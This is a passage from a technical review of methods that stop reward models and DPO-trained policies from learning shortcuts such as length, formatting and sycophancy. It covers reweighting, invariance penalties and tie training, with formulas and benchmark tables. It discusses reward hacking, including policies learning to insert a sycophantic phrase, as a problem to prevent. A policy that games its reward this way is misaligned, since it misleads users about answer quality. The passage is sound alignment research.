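Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, tested a filter that removes confident errors, but only for DPO. They split the data in half, trained one model on each half, and used each model to compute the loss on the other half. After repeating this three times, they ranked pairs by average loss and trained on the easiest ones. The ranking was stable across random starts and different samples of training data.

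The next table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a policy's answers beat GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Starting model and training data | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all pairs | 12.5 | 15.1 |
| Mistral 7B, easiest half | 28.9 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, all pairs | 15.5 | 18.2 |
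| Llama 3 8B, easiest half | 25.3 | 24.9 |

The reason for these large gains is less clear. To test whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% in a smaller dataset. Performance did not recover, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. The test can only rule out that most of these labels were wrong. If 30% of them were wrong, reversing every label would correct that 30% but make the other 70% wrong.

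The paper's examples suggest that pairs are difficult for different reasons. Moderately difficult pairs had correct labels but required long arithmetic or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Two of the three hardest pairs appeared to be mislabelled. In one, the prompt asked for a headline to be punctuated. The chosen answer added a long description of the Pacific coast, while the rejected answer just punctuated the headline.

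Gao, Li and colleagues propose that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their evidence is that the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A filter tuned for a small model could therefore discard pairs that a larger model would learn from.

Like filtering by PVI, this method may discard bias-conflicting pairs. The evidence is mixed. Gao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, and the gains in the table are smaller after controlling for length. But the difference in length between chosen and rejected answers was similar for easy and hard pairs, so the filter was not simply removing pairs in which the shorter answer won.

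Removing the difficult pairs did lower accuracy in mathematics. Mistral 7B scored 30.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, after training on all the pairs, 28.6% after training on the easiest 60%, and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. Gao, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of difficult maths pairs and to the model's failure to follow the required answer format.

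*FocalPO* (2025) reports a more direct comparison, again for DPO. It tested two weighting factors based on p, the probability that the model gives to the labelled order. The factor (1 − p), which emphasises wrongly ranked pairs, did worse than ordinary DPO, and p^0.05, which emphasises correctly ranked ones, did better. But the first factor is much stronger. It gives a pair with p = 0.1 nine times the weight of a pair with p = 0.9, while the second gives the pair with p = 0.9 only 12% more weight than the other. The comparison shows that strongly emphasising errors can be harmful, but a mild emphasis might not be.

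Results from DPO may not apply to reward models. A DPO margin depends on how much training has changed the policy's probability of writing each answer, so a pair can be hard because the policy cannot produce anything like the chosen answer. A reward model only has to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. Gao, Li and colleagues also limit their conclusions to DPO.

### Evidence for hard pairs

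Emphasising difficulty is safer when something other than the model's loss confirms the label. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Plug-and-Play Training Framework for Preference Optimization*, worked with maths problems whose final answers they could check. They sampled 16 solutions per problem from the model. The chosen answer was one of its correct solutions, or a reference solution if it had none, and the rejected answer contained its most common mistake. With c correct and e incorrect solutions, the weight was approximately

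w = 1 + e / (16c) if c > 0, and w = 1 + e / 16 if c = 0

A problem the model solved 4 times out of 16 got a weight of about 1.19, and one it never solved got a weight of 2. The weight multiplied the margin inside the loss instead of the loss itself, so it was not a sample weight in the usual sense.

Ma and colleagues tested three models with DPO and three of its variants, making 12 comparisons on 500 difficult maths problems. The weights improved accuracy in eight, made no difference in two, and lowered it in two. The largest gain was 2 percentage points, which is about one standard error for a single score on 500 problems. The results favour hard pairs only slightly, and they come from policies that are now old.

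The distance-based weights of Xie and colleagues improved reward models' accuracy on reasoning. These weights emphasise pairs such as two programs that differ by one faulty line. A filter that removes pairs with small score gaps could discard these pairs if the first reward model had not learned to detect the fault.

The confident errors that Singhal and colleagues found also suggest difficult pairs rather than wrong labels. The longer answer had usually lost in these pairs, so removing them would strengthen the length bias. Some of the labels may have been wrong, but random labelling errors alone would explain such a one-sided pattern only if the model already relied heavily on length. Checking a sample of these pairs by hand would show how many deserve extra weight.

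### What meta-reweighting can recover

A developer can learn the weights from a trusted validation set, as DORM's second stage does, instead of guessing from losses. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, by Qu, Li and Yuan, contains the recovery theorem mentioned earlier. The theorem is for DPO, but the same algebra applies to a Bradley–Terry reward model.

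For a given pair of answers, let η be the probability that a clean label favours the first answer, and let q be the probability that a label in the noisy training data does. Ordinary training leads to a margin of log[q/(1 − q)] in favour of the first answer. If labels for the first answer have weight g₁ and labels for the second have weight g₂, the margin becomes

log[q/(1 − q)] + log(g₁/g₂)

The clean validation loss is lowest when the margin is log[η/(1 − η)], so the best weights satisfy

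g₁/g₂ = [η/(1 − η)] / [q/(1 − q)]

With these weights, training on noisy labels gives the same margin as training on clean ones. The theorem determines only the ratio of the weights. The weighting recovers the strength of the preference but does not identify which individual labels are wrong.

If annotators reverse 20% of labels at random, the probability that a label favours the first answer falls from η = 0.9 to q = 0.74, and the margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The weights restore the margin by counting each label for the first answer 3.2 times as much as a label for the second. Random reversals below 50% shrink margins but never change which answer should win.

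One-sided errors are more harmful. Suppose the first answer is longer and η = 0.4, but annotators wrongly choose it in 30% of the cases where a clean label would favour the shorter one. Then q = 0.58, and ordinary training ranks the pair in the wrong order. Giving labels for the longer answer 0.48 times the weight of labels for the shorter one corrects this. In principle, meta-reweighting can therefore remove a bias that annotators share, if the validation labels do not contain it.

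The theorem rests on strong assumptions:

- Given the pair, its chance of entering the training or validation set does not depend on its clean label, and every pair could enter either set.
- The validation loss uses the clean probabilities.
- The weights and margins can take any value for each pair independently.
- Both levels of the optimisation reach their exact optimum on the full data distribution, not on a finite sample.

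The third assumption is the least realistic. A real dataset usually contains each pair once, with a single label, which is not enough to estimate η and q for that pair. The weighting method therefore has to generalise from other pairs, and a small weighting network may fail to separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones, just as a simple formula does.

Qu, Li and Yuan also tested a method that needs no clean labels, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The method translates each prompt into Chinese and back, and adjusts the weights so that the model prefers the same answer before and after translation. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on Reddit summaries and assistant dialogues after reversing some of the labels. The last column of the table follows from the average weights.

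| Data | Labels reversed (%) | Average weight, original label | Average weight, reversed label | Reversed labels' share of total weight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 20 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 10 |
| Summaries | 30 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 20 |
| Summaries | 40 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 33 |
| Dialogues | 20 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 15 |
| Dialogues | 30 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 24 |
| Dialogues | 40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 39 |

The method halved the influence of wrong labels in the easiest case and hardly changed it in the hardest. Policies trained with it still won more comparisons than they lost against ordinary DPO in all six settings, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. They also had slightly more net wins than a version with clean validation labels in five of the six.

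A much simpler rule, which weights each pair by the model's probability for the labelled order, did about as well in two settings and worse in the other four. The rule gives little weight to any pair that the model ranks in the opposite order to its label. This can help with randomly reversed labels, which a model is unlikely to predict, but it would also suppress correct labels that conflict with the bias.

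Consistency under translation has a similar weakness. The test translates only the prompt, so a model that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and the weighting network gets no signal for correcting this bias.

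## Invariance methods and their relation to reweighting

Reweighting acts on a shortcut indirectly, by changing how much each pair counts. Invariance methods build the requirement that the model not depend on the shortcut into the training objective, usually as a penalty that grows with that dependence. These methods are based on two definitions of invariance, which need different data and can favour different models.

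### Optimal in every environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses training data from several environments, such as different places or times. If cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, the link between cows and grass varies by country, unlike the link between cows and their shape. Pooling the photographs hides which link varies.

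Their definition concerns a representation Φ, the features that a model computes before its final prediction. Φ supports an invariant predictor if one final classifier minimises the loss in every environment at once. For the usual losses, this means that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment

for every value h that the environments share. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a proof of this equivalence.

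In one example, x₁ causes y, and y causes x₂. x₁ and the noise in y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression on both variables gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.09 and x₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A regression on x₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. It fits the training data less well but keeps working if x₂ later becomes unreliable.

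Finding the best representation exactly is a nested optimisation problem, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty instead:

loss = Σ over e of [R_e + λ (dR_e/dw at w = 1)²]

Here R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w is a number that multiplies the model's output. The penalty is zero when a slight rescaling of the output would not lower the loss in any environment.

For a reward model, the output is the margin. Suppose the model uses only length, with a margin of s on bias-aligned pairs and −s on bias-conflicting ones. If the longer answer wins a share π of the pairs in an environment, the derivative for that environment is s(σ(s) − π), which is zero only if s = 0 or σ(s) = π. If one group of annotators chooses the longer answer 60% of the time and another does so 80% of the time, only s = 0 makes the derivative zero for both, and a large λ pushes the length bias towards zero.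 If both groups choose it 60% of the time, the penalty does not change the ordinary solution, s ≈ 0.41.

The link between the shortcut and the label must therefore differ across environments. It hardly differs across the three text datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, where the longer answer is preferred at similar rates. It varies more across the multimodal datasets described earlier, but those also differ in who wrote and labelled the answers, so the link between quality and the label may vary too.

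Arjovsky and colleagues also proved that, under regularity conditions, a model trained for the worst environment is a stationary point of some weighted average of the environments' losses. In the regression example, no such average yields the predictor that uses x₁ alone. Weighting whole environments has the same limit in the length example, because any mixture of the two annotator groups still favours the longer answer in 60% to 80% of pairs. Balancing weights can bring that share down to 50% because they vary within an environment.

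The guarantee for invariant risk minimisation covers only linear models, and Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a similar result for nonlinear ones. The number of environments the guarantee requires grows with the size of the representation, although two or three were enough in the paper's experiments.

### A score that ignores the shortcut

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define invariance for individual inputs. Let Z be the shortcut, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. Counterfactual invariance to Z requires the predictor f to give all these versions of an input the same output:

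f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′

except on a set of inputs with zero probability. For a reward model with a length shortcut, an answer must get the same score as the version its writer would have produced at another length. This definition needs no environments, but training for it requires a measurement of Z or of something close to it.

Nobody observes both versions of most answers. Veitch and colleagues therefore derived conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data. The right condition depends on how the data arose:

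- If the label came first and influenced the text, the score must be independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label (the conditional condition).
- If the text came first and influenced the label, and a hidden common cause links the label to the shortcut, the score must be independent of the shortcut overall (the marginal condition).

If the text came first but data selection created the link, the conditional condition applies again, provided the shortcut carries no real information about the label. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

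Veitch and colleagues enforce these independence conditions by penalising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They tested the penalty on product reviews in which an artificial change to the words "the" and "a" served as the shortcut. Reviewers wrote the text to explain a star rating, so the label came first. With the conditional penalty, changing the shortcut reversed only 1.4% of predictions. The best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8%, and making it strong enough to produce invariance damaged accuracy. In a more natural dataset where the label also came first, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to the shortcut.

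In some preference data, the text comes before the label, as when people compare two finished answers. In POVID, the label came first because the developers made each rejected answer by inserting errors.

Invariance can also discard useful information. Suppose people choose the longer answer 80% of the time when a prompt asks for an explanation, and the shorter one 80% of the time when it asks for a single fact. A reward model that uses both the prompt and the length gets 80% of these pairs right. If the answers differ only in length, a counterfactually invariant model must score them equally, so it gets 50% right. Veitch and colleagues proved more generally that an invariant predictor leaves out everything the shortcut affects, even information that helps in every domain. Such a predictor has the best worst-case performance only when that information has no real value and some technical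 conditions hold.

### Matching score distributions

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied this approach to reward models. Their causal reward model (CRM) divides answers into bins by the value of the shortcut, such as length, and minimises

Bradley–Terry loss + λ × (sum of MMD between the score distributions of every two bins)

The unconditional version compares all answers, while the conditional version makes separate comparisons for chosen and rejected answers. Training requires the shortcut's value for each answer but doesn't require rewritten answers.

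In a test of sycophancy, they added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and otherwise to the rejected one. They then trained policies with the reward models and drew 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional version reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional version to 19.8%.

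The theory predicts that order because the researchers added the phrase after they knew the label. The theory also fits their test of discrimination, which used human choices between finished answers. In that test, the unconditional version had the lowest average bias coefficient, at 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the conditional version and 0.121 for ordinary training. These two experiments suggest choosing the penalty according to how the labels arose, but they aren't enough to establish the pattern.

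The conditional version can also reduce accuracy. In a test on film reviews, Wang, Zhao and colleagues removed data so that positive reviews always mentioned a particular concept, such as music. On reviews that mentioned the concept, policies trained with the ordinary reward model classified sentiment correctly 73.9% of the time on average. The unconditional version raised this to 88.0%, but the conditional version lowered it to 57.6%, even though it left the least bias.

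CRM's penalty can miss a bias because the Bradley–Terry loss constrains only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 words, another has answers of 500 and 600 words, and the length bins are "under 300" and "over 300". A model that scores each shorter answer 0 and each longer answer 1 has the same score distribution in both bins. The penalty is then zero, even though the model ranks every pair by length. Narrower bins reduce this problem but leave fewer answers in each bin.

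Wang, Zhao and colleagues compared CRM only with ordinary reward models, except in the length experiment, where the ordinary model also had a length penalty. In that experiment, CRM gave a better trade-off between win rate and length.

### PRISM

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, aim to handle several shortcuts at once. They treat changes such as lengthening an answer or altering its tone as a mathematical group of transformations. A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and averaging one over all transformations in a group makes it invariant to them. Their method, PRISM, replaces this average, which is too expensive to compute, with measured shortcut features:

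loss = −log σ(m − λ₁K) + λ₂C

K lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features. C is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature within a batch. Simple rules measure length and vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates features such as sycophancy.

The kernel term is a mild form of reweighting. Subtracting λ₁K from the margin multiplies the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss by

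(1 − σ(m − λ₁K)) / (1 − σ(m))

This factor is always between 1 and e^(λ₁K). Ye and colleagues kept λ₁ at or below 0.1, so the factor can raise a pair's weight by at most 11%. K is also the same whichever answer is longer, so it cannot distinguish bias-aligned pairs from bias-conflicting ones. If PRISM removes a bias, the correlation penalty is probably responsible.

The choice of features raises another problem. Ye and colleagues include GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness and creativity among the features they extract. Making a reward independent of helpfulness would remove much of what it should measure.

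PRISM, trained on a mixture of about 800,000 pairs, scored 87.8% on the original RewardBench, compared with 87.0% for GRM, which regularises the model's internal representation. On RM-Bench it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The RM-Bench baselines had different training data, so this lead is weak evidence for the method.

Ye and colleagues also report that PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy on RM-Bench. Yet its accuracy was 90.6% on Easy and 46.9% on Hard, a slightly larger gap than Skywork's. One possible reason is that scores can be uncorrelated with a feature across all prompts but still depend on it within each prompt, as in the example with two bins. Another is that PRISM had no feature for Markdown formatting, which RM-Bench varies along with length.

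Reward models trained with PRISM led to higher win rates than those trained the ordinary way or with two other debiasing methods, RRM and ODIN, when used to select answers or to label data for DPO. RRM adds artificial pairs to the training data, and ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length.

### DIR

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, penalise mutual information, which measures any statistical dependence between two variables, including dependence that a correlation misses. Their objective, called DIR, is to maximise

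I(predicted preference; prompt and answers) − λ I(predicted preference; b)

where b records the shortcut, for example whether the chosen answer is longer. The Bradley–Terry loss takes care of the first term. For the second, a small classifier tries to predict b from the difference between the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. The penalty is an estimated upper bound on the information:

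average of log q(b_i | Δh_i) − average of log q(b_j | Δh_i) over all i and j in the batch

Here Δh_i is the difference for pair i, and q is the classifier's probability. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier's predictions become uninformative. (The paper's printed loss has the opposite sign, which would increase the information. This is presumably a slip.)

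Since the classifier always receives the chosen answer minus the rejected one, predicting b means distinguishing aligned pairs from conflicting pairs. DIR therefore uses the same two groups as reweighting, but it trains the reward model to represent them similarly instead of changing how much each group influences training.

Li, Cheng and colleagues trained their length-debiased model on 80,000 Skywork pairs, which took 67 minutes, compared with 50 for ordinary training. The correlation between length and score on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. They then trained policies with several reward models and averaged the results over nine benchmarks. ALBM penalises the linear correlation with length, and InfoRM compresses the model's representation without targeting a particular bias. The third column leaves out TriviaQA.

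| Reward model used in training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Same, without TriviaQA (%) | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 66.6 | 55.7 |
| Skywork, ordinary | 63.3 | 65.1 | 56.9 |
| Product of experts | 63.1 | 65.0 | 57.9 |
| Ordinary, with length penalty | 61.4 | 63.1 | 56.5 |
| ALBM | 63.9 | 65.4 | 57.7 |
| InfoRM | 62.8 | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| DIR | 66.2 | 67.5 | 59.3 |

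DIR has the highest average in every column, but TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%, accounts for most of its gain on the first policy. Preference training is unlikely to have taught the policy so many facts, so it may have learned to answer in the form the test requires. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, the same policy won 19.7% of comparisons, while the policies trained with the other reward models won between 10.6% and 13.2%.

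Raising the penalty strength λ from 1 to 10 lowered the reward model's score on Easy comparisons from 88.9% to 74.9% and raised its score on Hard ones from 47.9% to 64.4%. The average over all three levels hardly changed, from 70.1% to 70.2%, but accuracy on RewardBench fell. Patterning, the reweighting method that uses influence estimates, produced a similar tradeoff with its main target.

An experiment by Li, Cheng and colleagues comes close to testing reweighting directly. They took a clean dataset and added pairs in which bold text or a list falsely marked the better answer. These pairs made up 2.1% of the data. They compared DIR with deleting the added pairs, which is the same as giving them zero weight, and with format decoupling, another debiasing method. A win rate of 50% means no bias.

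| Method | Win rate of bold version (%) | Win rate of list version (%) | RewardBench, mean of four categories (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Biased pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 78.4 |
| Format decoupling | 50.5 | 53.0 | 85.7 |
| DIR | 51.2 | 52.0 | 88.7 |

Deleting the false pairs removed the bias as well as DIR did, but accuracy on RewardBench was 10 points lower than with DIR and 6 points lower than with ordinary training. Differences this large are hard to explain, because the deleted pairs compared an answer with a reformatted copy of itself and so contained nothing useful about quality. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of this is chance. The deletion also required knowing exactly which pairs were false, information that is not available to adaptive methods.

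DIR can handle two shortcuts with two classifiers. On HelpSteer3 data with a sycophantic phrase added to 40% of the pairs, a length penalty alone raised Hard accuracy from 39.9% to 44.3%, and adding a sycophancy penalty raised it to 46.9%. Easy accuracy fell by about one point. DynaCF achieved similar gains on HelpSteer3, but with different base models and clean data.

Li, Cheng and colleagues did not test CRM because its code was not public. They criticise it for forcing chosen and rejected answers to have similar score distributions, but this misdescribes the method. CRM compares answers that have different values of the shortcut, and its conditional version never compares chosen answers with rejected ones.

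### Recovering hidden variables

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) separate the information in a text and then train a reward model on part of it. They assume that two kinds of hidden variables generate the text: Z_S, which depend on a measured shortcut S, and Z_C, which are independent of S.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which a model that matches the data distribution recovers Z_C up to an invertible transformation, so the recovered variable keeps all the information in Z_C and adds none from Z_S. The mapping from hidden variables to text must be invertible, and S must affect the probability of every event that depends on Z_S.

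The method, CARD, uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a few variables and then reconstructs it. An extra penalty keeps the estimated Z_C independent of S. A small reward model then receives only those variables.

The definition of Z_C can exclude features that people have good reason to value. If longer answers tend to contain more correct facts, for example, the number of correct facts depends on length and belongs to Z_S, so CARD would discard it.

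Ng and colleagues provide the only direct comparison with CRM. They varied how often the shortcut was right in the test data, and the table gives each model's worst-case accuracy across those variations.

| Method | Sycophancy | Concept bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Ordinary training | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |

CARD did best on both, but all the models were small, and an accuracy of 0.63 is low for choosing between two answers. For concept bias, a reward model that received all the hidden variables, including the shortcut variables Z_S, reached 0.55, so most of the improvement from 0.31 to 0.60 came from the autoencoder's representation and only 0.05 from removing Z_S. Removing Z_S did reduce the average measured bias from 0.42 to 0.15.

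### What balancing leaves in place

Balancing weights make the label independent of the shortcut, but the best reward model for the balanced data may still use the shortcut in combination with other features.

Suppose that after balancing, the longer answer is better in 50 of 100 pairs. In every pair, length adds one fact to the longer answer, and quality adds one fact to the better answer. The reward model takes the number of facts and the length as input, but not quality itself.

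| Better answer | Pairs | Extra facts in the longer answer | Choice from facts alone | Choice from facts and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 50 | 2 | Correct | Correct |
| Shorter | 50 | 0 | Random | Correct |

In the balanced pairs, length alone does not predict which answer is preferred, and counting facts predicts it 75% of the time. A model that counts facts and then deducts one from the longer answer is always right, so training on these pairs favors a deduction for length. Padding an answer without adding facts then lowers its score. Four of the five reward models in Fein and colleagues' audit scored padded answers lower, which this deduction could explain even if the sample weights did not overcorrect.

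Whether the deduction violates counterfactual invariance depends on what "changing only the length" means. If a longer version would naturally include another fact, the extra fact and the deduction cancel, so the score stays the same. The model that ignores length then violates invariance, because its score rises with the extra fact. If the longer version adds only padding, the model with the deduction violates invariance and the model that ignores length does not. CRM would not penalize the model with the deduction, since its scores have the same distribution for longer and shorter answers.

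Balancing and invariance penalties can therefore complement each other, as in Puli and colleagues' X-ray method, which uses both.

### Turning errors into environments

Environment inference connects the two approaches more directly. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, wanted to use invariance methods on data with no environment labels. Their procedure

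1. trains a reference model in the ordinary way, so that it learns the shortcut;
2. freezes it and divides the examples into two environments so that its invariance penalty is as large as possible;
3. trains a new model with an invariance method on those environments.

The earlier 80/20 example illustrates the second step. A length-only reference model has a margin of 1.39 on the aligned pairs and −1.39 on the conflicting ones. Each aligned pair contributes −0.28 to the derivative in the penalty, and each conflicting pair contributes 1.11. These contributions cancel over all 100 pairs, but the division that makes the penalty largest puts all the aligned pairs in one environment and all the conflicting pairs in the other. The biased model's errors therefore determine the environments, just as they determine which examples JTT repeats.

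Invariant risk minimisation then adds up the average loss in each environment, so the 20 conflicting pairs have as much total weight as the 80 aligned ones. This balances the two groups even when λ = 0. The penalty also requires the model to be optimal in each group separately.

That requirement can be harmful, because the division into environments depends on the label. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting a dataset by arbitrary variables can destroy the invariance one wants to find. Suppose quality and length are unrelated, and annotators weigh them equally, choosing an answer with probability σ(q + z). Here q is 1 if the answer is better and −1 if it is worse, and z is 1 if it is longer and −1 if it is shorter. The better answer wins 64% of the aligned pairs and 81% of the conflicting pairs. No model that judges only quality is optimal in both environments, so the penalty discourages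 reliance on quality as well as length.

This problem does not arise if the shortcut is unrelated to quality among pairs with the same label and points to the winner equally often for either label. A sycophantic phrase added after labelling meets both conditions, but length may not if it influenced the human choices. In that case, weighting the two groups without the penalty is safer.

### Why the data alone are not enough

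Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that learning invariant features from pooled data is impossible in general without environment labels, other extra information or further assumptions. A small example shows why. Suppose two cues, A and B, each point to the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and are independent given the label. Two different histories could have produced these data:

| History | A is right, first half (%) | A is right, second half (%) | B is right, first half (%) | B is right, second half (%) |
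|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is stable | 80 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| B is stable | 60 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Shuffling the halves together gives the two datasets the same distribution. An algorithm that receives only the shuffled pairs therefore cannot keep A in the first case and B in the second, no matter how many pairs it receives.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues also gave conditions under which extra information, such as the time or place of collection, makes the problem solvable. The information must reveal groups across which each shortcut's link to the label changes but the invariant features' link to the label stays the same. The inferred environments in the annotator example fail the second condition.

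A shortcut model supplies the missing assumption. Training it only on length assumes that length is the shortcut, and training it without images assumes that the shortcut is in the text. LfF's shortcut model receives the whole input, so LfF assumes that the shortcut is whatever a network learns first. If B is the easier cue, LfF treats B as the shortcut under both histories and is wrong under the second. Low training loss does not reveal this mistake, so detecting it requires data from another source or a person's judgement about which cue matters.

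CRM, PRISM, DIR and the tested version of CARD make the assumption explicit by requiring a measurement of the shortcut. Ng and colleagues also have a theorem that uses labels from several people instead of this measurement. It assumes that each person's reward is a linear function of the hidden variables, that everyone relies on all the legitimate variables, and that no shortcut influences everyone. This approach could separate out a quirk that only some annotators share, but if all of them favoured longer answers, length would count as part of what people value.

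## Adding rewritten pairs and ties to the training data

Reweighting only changes how much existing pairs count, so it cannot supply bias-conflicting pairs that the data lack. Developers can add new pairs instead. Some methods add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in shortcut features. Others rewrite existing answers so that a shortcut favors the worse answer.

### Why more of the same data does not help

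Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out where a model's reliance on a shortcut comes from. They analysed DPO for a policy whose margin is a weighted sum of feature differences. The same mathematics covers the earlier two-feature reward model, with the margin

m = az + bq

where z is the difference in length and q the difference in quality, both taken as chosen minus rejected. While margins are small, the loss is nearly quadratic, and training settles at

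a = 2 × (E[q²] E[z] − E[zq] E[q]) / (E[z²] E[q²] − E[zq]²)

where E is an average over the training pairs. Length can get a non-zero coefficient because chosen answers are longer on average (E[z] ≠ 0) or because differences in length go along with differences in quality (E[zq] ≠ 0). Collecting more pairs from the same source changes neither average, so it only makes the estimate of the biased coefficient more precise.

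In the earlier example with 80 aligned and 20 conflicting pairs, the formula gives a = 0.67 and b = 1.33. The ratio a/b is 0.50, the same as in the table for ordinary training.

The correlation term has a minus sign, so a becomes negative if balancing brings E[z] to zero while longer answers still tend to have more of the other feature. This negative weight is the deduction for length that remained after balancing in the fact-counting example.

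Moya, Semendinger and colleagues prove that the coefficient is "generically" non-zero, meaning that it is zero only in special cases. In one important case, people choose by quality alone, with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and the model measures quality perfectly. The two terms then cancel and a = 0, however strongly length and quality are correlated. Correlation alone therefore doesn't produce a length bias. Either the shortcut must also influence the labels, or the model must measure quality imperfectly, so that length makes up for what the model misses. Real reward models almost certainly meet the second condition.

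Their neural network experiment meets it too, because the network received noisy signs of quality mixed with shortcut features. When they reversed the shortcut at test time, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

### How a tie weakens a shortcut

Tie training labels the winner of each added tie at random, or includes the tie once in each order. The loss function stays the same. With both orders, the average loss on a tie and its gradient are

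loss = −½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

∇loss = ½ tanh(m/2) ∇m

Since the two answers are equally good, q = 0 and the margin is az. The gradient therefore changes a but not b. It is zero when the model scores the answers equally, and it grows with the margin until it levels off.

Training on randomly labelled ties pushes the model's margin towards zero on average. If the model favours the longer answer by a margin of 3, the update factor is 0.05 for a label that agrees and 0.95 for one that disagrees, so the average push towards zero has a factor of 0.45.

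The next table adds ties to the 100 pairs in the two-feature example, using the small-margin formula.

| Ties added | Difference in length within each tie | a/b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.50 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.08 |

Doubling the difference in length has the same effect as using four times as many ties. The formula overstates the benefit of very large differences, because the true gradient levels off.

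Ties have two advantages over sample weights. A weight that is too large turns a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones, whereas the loss on an exact tie is lowest when length has no effect. Ties should also keep working during long training. Positive weights lose their effect once a model ranks every pair correctly, but no model can do that when each tie appears twice, with a different answer labelled the winner each time. In the two-feature example, b can grow without limit while the ties drive a to zero. This argument fails if each tie appears only once with a random label, because a large network could memorise which answer won.

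### Tests of tie training

In the neural network experiment, making ties 25% of the training data raised accuracy when the shortcut was reversed from about 25% to about 70%. The benefit was small when there was little training data.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues also used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better, but building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details were almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. The ties paired hotels of nearly equal quality. In informative ties, one hotel had the most favourable irrelevant details and the other the least favourable. In uninformative ties, these details followed the small difference in quality. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a 2026 post about the study, reports results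 for both kinds of tie.

| Training data | Correlation as in training (%) | Correlation removed (%) | Correlation reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92 | 74 | 64 |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91 | 82 | 77 |
| With 30% informative ties | 92 | 83 | 87 |

The models trained with ties had more training data, but the number of ties was the same for both kinds, so the ten-point difference in the last column must come from the content of the ties. Remaining reliance on the shortcut can't fully explain the last row, because it would make accuracy lowest when the correlation was reversed, but it was lowest when the correlation was removed.

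Ties may be cheap to collect. The post suggests letting annotators declare two answers equally good, and its authors have the impression that some companies already do this but discard the ties. It also suggests asking a language model to change an answer in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or other models check the result. Widely varied ties can weaken shortcuts that nobody has identified. A pair built so that a shortcut favors the worse answer weakens that shortcut more than a tie does, but someone must identify the shortcut first, and too many such pairs can reverse the bias.

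The quality of the ties depends on how accurately the two answers are judged to be equal. One commenter on the post pointed out that developers can see only how good an answer looks under careful inspection. The reply conceded that tie training cannot go beyond that standard, though it can reduce reliance on how good an answer looks at a glance.

A bias that annotators share would also remain. If they value length, they will rate a long answer equal to a shorter but slightly better one, and a model trained on such ties learns to let length make up for lower quality.

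### Choosing the most useful ties

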